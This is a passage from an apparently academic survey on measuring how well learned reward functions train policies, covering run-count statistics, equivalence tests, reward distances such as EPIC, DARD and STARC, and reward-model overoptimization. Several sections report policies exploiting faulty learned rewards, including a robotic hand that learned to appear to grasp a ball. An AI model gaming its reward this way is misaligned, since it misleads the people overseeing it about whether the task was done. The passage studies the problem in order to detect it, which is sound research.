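The training run is therefore the unit of analysis. Testing a policy on 10,000 episodes instead of 100 measures that policy more precisely, but doesn't show what another run would produce. The permutation test in *CriticHack* accounted for this by shuffling whole runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated the mistake of resampling only the test items. When runs varied substantially, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't help. *Fairness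 Beyond a Single Run* (2026) likewise warns that intervals calculated for released models leave out the variation between training runs.

Averages can also hide rare failures. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) found that about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, did very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, which makes DQN look better and more consistent than it is. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few.

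In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that median scores across the games needed 50 to 100 runs to settle, far more than the 3 to 10 that researchers usually make. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and needs fewer runs. It suits comparisons over many games, but is risky for judging a learned reward on one task. If the policies in two of twenty runs learn to exploit R̂, those runs matter most, and the interquartile mean discards both, whereas a plot of every run shows them.

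### Reward seeds above policy seeds

Chance also affects reward learning, for example through which clips people compare and how the reward network is initialised. McKinney and colleagues retrained five policies on each of ten learned rewards. Policies trained on the same bad reward all share its faults, so the 50 policies are not 50 independent tests of the reward-learning method.

Suppose the average true return varies between learned rewards with a standard deviation of 3, and between policies trained on one reward with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the overall average is then

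3²/10 + 2²/50 = 0.98

so the standard error is 0.99. Treating the 50 policies as independent gives (3² + 2²)/50 = 0.26 and a standard error of 0.51, which is about half the correct figure. Training 100 policies on each reward would only reduce the correct figure to 0.95. Learning 50 rewards and training one policy on each would reduce it to 0.51 with no more policy training than before, though it requires more human data.

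Repeating policy training with different seeds is enough to support a claim about one frozen reward, such as Robometer. A claim that a method learns good rewards also requires repeating the reward learning, because the number of learned rewards limits the precision of the result.

### Equal tuning for every reward

Researchers usually try several settings of an algorithm and keep the best, which inflates the reported score. If all the settings are equally good and each average has a standard error of 1, the best of two will look about 0.56 too high and the best of ten about 1.54 too high. Trying ten settings for R and two for R̂ therefore adds about 1 to the measured gap between them. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for each method, then running the chosen setting again with fresh seeds and reporting only those runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement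 Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends reporting whether every method had the same tuning budget and using at least five seeds while tuning.

When the reward is learned, the score used to choose the algorithm's settings also matters. Choosing R̂'s settings by true return favours settings that optimize R̂ too weakly to exploit its faults. That may be sensible for a company that wants a good policy and can measure true return, but it makes L more negative and hides M. To diagnose the reward, the researcher should choose R̂'s settings by learned return and R's by true return, so that each optimizer is tuned to the reward it is given.

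### An interval for the gap

Suppose the medium optimizer's averages of 9 on R and 6 on the clip reward come from five runs each, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.5. Welch's method, which allows for unequal spreads, gives an interval in three steps:

1. The standard error of the gap is √(1.5²/5 + 2.5²/5) = √1.70 = 1.30.
2. The degrees of freedom, which allow for having estimated the spreads from few runs, are 1.70² / (0.45²/4 + 1.25²/4) = 6.5, where 0.45 and 1.25 are the two terms under the root.
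3. For 6.5 degrees of freedom, the 95% multiplier is 2.40, so the interval is 3 ± 2.40 × 1.30, or −0.1 to 6.1.

The gap of 3 could therefore be 0 or 6.

The bootstrap is an alternative that resamples the observed runs thousands of times and doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. Patterson and colleagues use it by default, but Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's method and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. In their data, the bootstrap's false positive rate with small samples was about 10% instead of the intended 5%. With five or ten runs per reward, Welch's interval is the safer choice, though it can't account for a rare failure that didn't occur in any of those runs.

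Pairing runs can narrow the interval. If the runs on R and R̂ share environment seeds, and so share features such as starting positions, the researcher can analyse the difference within each pair, which cancels some of the randomness they share. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, since otherwise a small change to the agent also changes the situations it meets.

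An interaction is noisier than a single gap because it combines four averages instead of two. If the spreads are equal, its standard error is √2 times as large, so measuring it as precisely takes twice as many runs per cell. The size of the effect matters even more, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to its square. Detecting the clip reward's change of −3 takes about seven times as many runs as detecting the rating reward's change of +8, so misalignment this severe is easier to establish than learning difficulty.

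A single run per cell is not enough even in a large design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of small language models, fitted as many effects as it had configurations, so one seed per configuration left no data to estimate the noise between runs. The researchers had to repeat runs to estimate it directly. Several rewards and optimizers also produce many gaps to compare, and some will look significant by chance. It helps to name the main comparison in advance, such as the gap under the strongest optimizer.

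### Showing that a gap is small

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm whose averages differed by 1,382. With five runs of each, the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). If the true difference was that large, the test had a 51% chance of missing it with five runs of each and a 19% chance with ten. With ten runs of each, they found a significant difference.

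To claim that R̂ trains policies as well as R does, the researcher needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin δ below which a gap would not matter in practice. The gap counts as negligible if its whole 90% interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per method when the true gap is 0:

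n ≥ 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate, and 1.282 to an 80% chance of passing the test. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a gap below 5 points wouldn't matter. Then n is at least 2 × 25 × 8.57 / 25 = 17.1, so the experiment needs 18 runs on each reward. With five runs on each and the same standard deviation, the interval would be about ±5.9 points, and the test would fail even if the observed gap were exactly 0. Halving the margin raises the requirement to about 70 runs on each. If the true gap is 2 points instead of 0, the original margin requires about 35 runs on each.

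Knopov and Shvai applied the formula to one of Knopov's earlier studies, which had compared two training methods with two runs each. The scores differed by less than 0.006, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the design had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. It would have needed 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

These calculations depend on an accurate estimate of σ. Because σ was estimated from so few runs, the approximate 95% range for that figure of 12 was 4 to 3,542. Colas and colleagues show that underestimating σ from a five-run pilot could lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed, and they recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot. Where that is impractical, Knopov and Shvai suggest using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance in the formula instead of the estimate.

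## Comparing the reward functions without training a policy

The designs so far mostly depend on trained policies, and any training run can fail. M, the true return lost by optimizing R̂ perfectly, depends only on the two reward functions and the environment, so a researcher who has both functions can compare them directly. Doubling a reward or adding potential shaping can greatly change its values but never changes which policies are optimal. A useful distance therefore has to ignore both changes, and subtracting one reward from the other doesn't.

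### EPIC step by step

The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) of Gleave and colleagues takes three steps:

1. Remove any potential shaping by replacing each reward with an adjusted one: C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Here E is an average over states S and S′, drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and over actions A, drawn from another.
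2. Draw steps from a coverage distribution, which determines the steps on which we compare the rewards and how often each one counts. Compute the correlation ρ between C(R) and C(R̂) over these steps.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance: D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The first step works because shaping also changes the average rewards. Shaping lowers the reward for every step out of state s by Φ(s). The term −R(s, A, S′) subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which adds Φ(s) back. The term γR(s′, A, S′) removes γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiplier. It is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

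Suppose a robot can be in a hall or on a charging dock, and can move to or stay in either place. Its owner wants it on the dock, so R is 1 for every step that ends there. A shaped version of R uses a potential of 2 on the dock and 0 in the hall. A learned reward R̂ gives 1 for arriving on the dock but nothing for staying. With γ = 0.9 and every state and step equally likely, the values are:

| Step | R | R with shaping | R̂ | C(R) | C(R with shaping) | C(R̂) |
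|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Hall to dock | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

For example, R̂ averages 0.5 over steps that start in the hall, 0 over steps that start on the dock, and 0.25 overall. The adjusted reward for staying in the hall is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.275.

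R and its shaped version have the same adjusted values, so their distance is 0. Without the adjustment, their correlation would be 0.81 and their distance 0.31. The correlation between C(R) and C(R̂) is 0.10, which gives a distance of 0.67. This large distance is justified because a robot following the optimal policy for R̂ drives on and off the dock forever. If it starts in the hall, its true return is 5.3 instead of 10, so M is 4.7.

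Gleave and colleagues' Path and Cliff rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though they can't be distinguished by rollouts on a grid without slipping. Two other rewards on the same grid have a distance of 0 because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other, though they look quite different.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions,

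M ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K comes from a condition on coverage. Take the optimal policies for R and R̂, and the probability that each of them takes a particular step at a particular time. This probability must never exceed K times the step's probability under the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy is certain to take a step that makes up one in a thousand of the comparisons, K is at least 1,000. If the comparisons leave that step out, no K satisfies the condition and the theorem guarantees nothing.

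In practice the bound is very loose. Each of the dock robot's four steps makes up a quarter of the comparisons, and its optimal policies take every step with probability 1, so K is 4. If we take ‖R‖₂ to be the root mean square, 0.71, the bound on M is about 300, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound would rule something out only if the distance D were below 0.022. The theorem is more useful for showing that M shrinks to 0 as D does, in any environment that meets the coverage condition, including those where nobody has tested the reward.

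There is no matching lower bound. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return, so M is 0 even if the rewards are opposites. A large distance is therefore a reason to suspect that M is large, but it doesn't prove it.

An EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward can show that a return gap comes from training. The lobby robot's shaped rewards produced gaps of −2.5 and 2.5 when training was short. Their EPIC distance from the true reward is 0, so M is 0 and both gaps come entirely from training.

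### Retrained policies in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested four learned rewards in PointMaze, a simulated task of steering around a wall to a goal. They fitted one by regression to the true reward's values and one to synthetic preference comparisons. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward network to distinguish a policy's behaviour from an expert's demonstrations while training the policy to make this difficult. One of these two rewards depended only on states and the other on states and actions.

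The researchers then froze each reward and trained new policies on it with PPO, using nine seeds. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on steps from a policy acting at random, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of original policy | True return after retraining | True return after retraining, wall moved |
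|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Retraining on the frozen rewards gave returns of −27 and −31, even though the researchers had run the method with five seeds and kept the one with the best true return, which favoured the method.

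The retrained returns alone could mean either that the adversarial rewards were wrong or that PPO couldn't learn from them. PPO succeeded on the regression and preference rewards, but the adversarial ones may have been harder to learn from. The distances don't depend on PPO, so they help separate the two explanations. If the adversarial rewards had differed from the true reward only in shaping or scale that made learning harder, their distances would have been close to 0. Instead, they were at least five times those of the preference reward under every coverage distribution. The adversarial rewards therefore contained real errors on the steps compared, and these errors are the most likely cause of the low returns.

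PPO may still have made the result worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards were reasonable on the steps their original policies took but failed on the steps a new policy takes early in training. Such a reward might still score good behaviour highest, as with the retrained HalfCheetah policies. Applying the optimization verification test to the original and retrained policies could show whether PPO had also failed.

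The distances also help interpret the negative gap in the last column. With the wall moved, the 95% intervals for return were −7.1 to −5.8 for policies trained on the true reward and −5.2 to −4.9 for those trained on the preference reward. The intervals don't overlap, so training on the true reward probably fell short of the best achievable return. The preference reward's distance is small but above 0, so the higher return of policies trained on it doesn't mean that it describes the task better than the true reward does.

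### When a small distance is misleading

Gleave and colleagues built a reward named Mirage to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy acting at random rarely gets there, and an expert has no reason to. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random steps and 0.00005 on expert steps, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. Policies trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4.

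The distance was 0.397 on steps from the mixture. Its expert phases often took the agent around the wall, and its random phases then led it away from the goal, so some of the compared steps were near the false target. The researchers knew where the fault was, but someone testing an ordinary learned reward doesn't know which rare states to include. In this case the return gap of about 25 was a better warning than two of the three distances, because training pushes the policy toward states with high learned reward.

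Broad coverage creates a different problem. To remove shaping, EPIC pairs each state with randomly drawn next states, so it evaluates rewards on steps that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such steps and may give them almost any value. Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated this in the Reacher simulation and in Bouncing Balls, a simulation in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls. One of their rewards was a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones. No policy can encounter the noise, so this reward should count as equivalent to the true one.

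The table gives distances from the true reward, measured on steps from a policy that acts at random and averaged over five repetitions of the whole experiment. DARD is Wulfe and colleagues' alternative to EPIC.

| Environment and reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, true reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls, noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
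| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, true reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher, noise on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The noisy reward had a large EPIC distance from the true reward in both environments. In Reacher, the preference reward had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the regression reward did, although policies trained on the preference reward did far worse than those trained on the regression reward. Adding impossible steps to the regression reward's training data reduced its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls from 0.690 to 0.014, so the large distance had come from steps that could never affect a policy.

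EPIC can miss a fault completely when episodes can end. One of the lobby robot's learned rewards added 1 to the true reward on every step, which made standing in the corridor forever optimal and gave an M of 4.5. EPIC ignores added constants, so the distance between the two rewards is 0 if we compare only steps taken before an episode ends. The regret bound assumes that the process never stops. To apply it here, a researcher has to treat the end of an episode as a state the robot can never leave, with a reward of 0 under both functions, and include that state in the comparison.

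### DARD and STARC

DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) keeps EPIC's three steps but uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. Wulfe and colleagues define the adjusted reward as

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state that could follow action A in state s, and S″ is one that could follow A in s′. The first two averages use only possible steps. The last one pairs S′ with a state reached from s′, so its steps may not be quite possible, but they are much closer to real ones than EPIC's random pairs.

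Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't affect DARD and that DARD has the properties expected of a distance, such as satisfying the triangle inequality, but they don't prove a regret bound. DARD assumes that the environment will work the same way after deployment, whereas EPIC is designed to allow for changes in how it works. Where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, DARD can mostly reflect noise in the learned reward. They found this in PointMaze and advise against using DARD in such environments.

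The results also give a reason to be cautious about interpreting the size of a distance. DARD ranks the two Reacher rewards correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014 while their returns differ by almost 50. The Bouncing Balls preference reward has a larger distance than either of them, yet the policies trained on it were good. PPO may also have caused some of Reacher's lost return, since the table reports the returns of trained policies.

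STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances by Skalse and colleagues, has stronger guarantees. It ignores differences in scale, in shaping, and in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes when the expected reward is the same. None of these can affect the ranking of policies. Suppose an action leads to the hall or the dock with equal probability. A reward of 4 in the hall and 0 on the dock has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in either place, so each policy has the same expected return under both reward functions. EPIC and DARD can treat these reward functions as different, but STARC treats them as equivalent.

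A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Choose any policy π and compute V(s), its expected return from each state s under the reward in question. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the states S′ that can follow. This is one of several permitted adjustments.
2. Divide the adjusted rewards by their overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
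3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the dock robot, if π chooses between the hall and the dock at random, the first step gives the same adjusted values as EPIC. The methods differ when some steps are impossible or an action has several possible outcomes.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret over all pairs of policies. If the distance is small, switching to a policy with an equal or higher return under the learned reward cannot lose much true return, whereas if it is large, some such switch loses a lot. They also prove that any other distance with both kinds of bound must agree with STARC up to constant factors, and that EPIC has neither bound for this kind of regret. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, although STARC can also be computed in continuous environments.

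Even the lower bound doesn't show that M is large, because the worst pair may not include an optimal policy, as with the kitchen robot whose learned reward ranks the behaviours A, C, B. STARC also depends on how the environment works, so a researcher must recompute it if the environment's behaviour changes.

### Comparing rankings of trajectories

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues doesn't require R, only someone's ranking of some trajectories, meaning recorded runs. We compare that ranking with the order of the runs' learned returns. If P pairs are in the same order in both and Q pairs are reversed, and there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q). With ties it is

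(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X is the number of pairs tied only in the learned ranking and Y the number tied only in the person's.

In the driving example, the reward that gives a crash −50 ranks the driver who crashes on one trip in ten above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The other five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Reversing only the best two behaviours would also give 0.67, so the coefficient doesn't show whether a mistake affects the optimal policy.

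The runs must also start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Walking to the far room has a true return of 4.5 from the lobby and 5 from the corridor. With the helpful shaping, both returns are 0, so the shaped reward produces a tie even though it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Gleave and colleagues found a similar problem when they correlated the returns of whole episodes with random starting states, which gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

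Two user studies tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. In the first, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid task with food and water that Booth and colleagues used. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs, which the researchers generated from the true measure of success. Muslimani and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen reward trained better policies on average across three algorithms and many settings. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. They rated the workload at 3.2 out of 7 without the coefficient and 2.0 with it.

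*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the second study, which used a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land on a pad. All of them saw the returns of paired runs and which run the expert preferred, but only six saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both studies used trained policies to judge the rewards, so they support the coefficient as a guide to rewards that train well, which is slightly different from alignment.

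Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient. In Reacher, policies trained on these rewards averaged −23.3, compared with −30.6 for rewards fitted with the usual loss and −3.5 for the true reward. The cause of the remaining gap of about 20 from the true reward is again unidentified. If a reward was trained to agree with one set of comparisons, its coefficient has to be measured on a different set.

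Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer the coefficient to policy returns partly because it tests how a reward ranks all kinds of runs, not just the best. They say this requires a large and diverse set of runs. Their 500 runs came from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they range from poor to good but may include nothing like the behaviour that training on R̂ would produce. A reward can therefore score well on the available runs and still lead to bad behaviour. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward that produced the spinning arm ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, which is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.93.

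### Low error does not guarantee low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies this problem mathematically. It measures a learned reward's error as the average absolute difference between R̂ and R over the training data's distribution, divided by the range of R. It calls the distribution safe if every reward function with an error of at most ε has an optimal policy with regret below a limit L. Regret is expressed as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible returns.

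The first result is encouraging. If the data cover every combination of state and action, some ε is small enough to make the distribution safe. A sufficient condition is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of true returns)/(range of R) × (probability of the rarest combination) × L

and no condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2. For the dock robot, with its four combinations equally common and a regret limit of 10%, ε has to be below about 0.018. With a million equally common combinations and the same limit, it has to be below 0.00000007, and uneven data make the requirement stricter still.

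At any error that researchers can achieve in practice, many realistic distributions are unsafe. Suppose each clip counts as a single action, and the kitchen robot sweeps everything into the bin (C) in one clip out of 200. R̂ scores A and B correctly, at 10 and 4, but gives C a score of 11 instead of 0. The average error is 11/200 = 0.055, or 0.55% of the range of R, yet the optimal policy for R̂ chooses C, the worst outcome, every time. The general theorem follows the same pattern. A reward function can be almost perfect on average and still make a bad policy optimal if the data rarely cover the situations that policy visits.

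More data of the right kind may not solve this. If more than 100 bad policies visit entirely separate situations, at least one policy's situations must make up less than 1% of the data. No data distribution is then safe if the learned reward function can have an average error of 1%. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that could write the same dangerous answer in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain almost no examples of some of these styles. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't remove the problem if that policy gives the bad answers a low enough probability.

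These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward function fits the data, but not that a neural network would learn it. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how many errors seen in practice have this cause. Mirage was also deliberately constructed, but the Reacher arm's reward came from an ordinary fitting procedure.

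When an important step is thinly covered, a small distance between two reward functions is no more reassuring than a low test error. EPIC's regret bound multiplies the distance by a factor K, which grows as coverage of that step shrinks, so the distance has to shrink in proportion to keep the bound the same.

### What a distance can replace

When R is available, a distance can replace policy training as a first screen. On a simple task where an agent moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues computed 25 rough EPIC distances in 17 seconds. They estimated that training policies with three seeds would take more than four hours. Unlike the return gap, a distance can also show whether two rewards differ by more than scale and shaping on the steps compared.

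A distance ignores shaping, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular algorithm will learn from R̂ within a given budget. That still requires training, as does searching for rare states where R̂ is far too high. The two approaches work best together. After training on R̂, ideally with several optimizers, the researcher can add those runs to the coverage distribution and compute the distance again. With Mirage, the runs would include the false target, and we would expect the distance to rise sharply. If the distance stays close to 0 and the policies still do badly under R, the training is the more likely cause.

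## When the true reward is not available

Most of the experiments so far used simulators, games and grids with a true reward. A company that trains a chatbot on human preferences has only labels recording which of two answers someone preferred. It can compute returns under a reward learned from those labels, but it can't train a policy on R or compute any policy's true return. It therefore can't measure the return gap, let alone split it into M, L and T.

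There may not even be a single R to approximate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between annotators. If half the annotators prefer brief answers and half prefer thorough ones, a reward fitted to all their labels will score both kinds about equally, which matches neither group's preferences.

Without the true reward, researchers estimate true return with a substitute, such as a larger reward model, a task with checkable answers or new human ratings. The measured gap between the two policies includes the substitute's errors, which cancel only if it overrates both by the same amount.

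### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by replacing the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

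As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the curves well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- PPO: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. At d = 5, the gold score returns to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

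When the gold score falls while the small model's score keeps rising, the optimization verification test shows that the small model is misaligned with the gold model, because it scores a later policy above an earlier one while the gold model scores the earlier one higher. A failure of PPO can't explain the fall. How much harm the misalignment does still depends on the optimizer. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its best policy had a higher gold score than best-of-n achieved with the same reward.

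Researchers can also use a gold model for the missing arm by training a policy on it directly, as Razin and colleagues did with ArmoRM. But the comparison then shows whether R̂ agrees with the gold model, not with people. Gao and colleagues warn that the labels may not match what people want, citing a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. They also warn that reward models may be correlated with each other, so results from this setup may not carry over to real human labels.

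Misalignment can go undetected when the gold model and the learned reward have correlated errors. Suppose a policy can give a concise answer, which people would rate 8, or a padded one, which they would rate 5. The gold model scores these answers 6 and 7, and the learned reward scores them 5 and 9. Both models overrate padding, so M is 0 by the gold model's scores, although it is 3 by the human ratings. Conversely, if only the gold model overrates padding, a correct learned reward looks misaligned.

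*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments of the answers instead of a gold model's score. The PPO formula fitted the win rates from these judgments with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The rise and fall is therefore not peculiar to one gold model, but GPT-4 may make some of the same mistakes as people, as well as different ones.

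### Checkable answers and new human ratings

In mathematics and coding, a program can check answers without a learned judge, but Shang and colleagues point out that these checks are imperfect too. Mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and unit tests can't cover every way a program might fail.

A checker that misreads answers can make two equally accurate policies appear to differ. If both policies solve 70% of the problems, but the checker marks 2% of one policy's correct answers wrong and 10% of the other's because of how the answers are written, their measured scores are 68.6% and 63%, a gap of 5.6 points.

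The choice of task can matter more than the choice of checker. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports training one language model with the same recipe, using reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model produced the best scores on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, and about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%. A researcher who used only the programming tests would have thought the reward models equally good.

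New human ratings are the closest substitute for R, but they are expensive. If people prefer one policy's answers to another's 55% of the time, a researcher needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Following four reward models through 20 stages of training would take about 63,000 comparisons. The ratings also contain the raters' mistakes. When similar people provide the training labels and the final ratings, the same misleading answers can fool both groups, a correlation that worried Casper and colleagues. Some of the measured gap may also be disagreement between the two groups if they differ.

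The policy with the higher preference rate can have the lower average return. Suppose one policy always gives answers with a true reward of 5, while another gives answers with a reward of 6 on 60% of prompts and −10 on the rest. People prefer the second policy's answer 60% of the time, but its average return is −0.4. A learned reward that scores the first policy higher ranks the two policies correctly, even though most of the ratings favour the second.

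### RewardBench 2 and the choice of optimizer

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled answers, which doesn't require training a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a benchmark and tests how well its scores predict later results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

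The best-of-n experiment used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose.

They also trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table gives the range of scores for each group of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

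| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with unfamiliar prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

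Very low benchmark scores predicted poor PPO results. But among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO. The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but training on them barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The reward models in the last row were trained on a different set of prompts from the one used for PPO.

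Without the three deliberately bad reward models, the published best-of-16 and PPO scores have a correlation of −0.54. The exact figure depends on which reward models the researchers chose, but the ranking also reverses in individual pairs. For example, one Llama-based reward model beat the weakest of the nine Tulu-based ones by 8.4 points in best-of-16 but lost to it by 5.7 points after PPO.

This is the same confound as in the return gap. Both reward models stayed frozen, so their alignment did not change between the two tests, yet changing the optimizer reversed their order. Someone who had run only PPO might have blamed the Llama-based reward model for misalignment, even though it ranked higher under best-of-16.

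The poor PPO results have at least two possible explanations. PPO may have failed to raise the learned reward much, for instance because the reward barely distinguished between Tulu's likely answers. Or it may have raised the learned reward by finding bad answers that rarely appear among 16 samples. Applying the optimization verification test to the final policies would help distinguish these explanations. Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty and the difference remained, so one badly chosen penalty probably isn't the cause.

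Their PPO figures are the best intermediate results over several settings, which would hide a decline late in training. *R-Align* (2026) shows such a decline. It compares the same kind of training with two reward models of similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse across general, scientific, programming and instruction-following tests. Since optimization did raise RRM-32B's score, the fault lies with the reward, at least as far as those tests measure quality.

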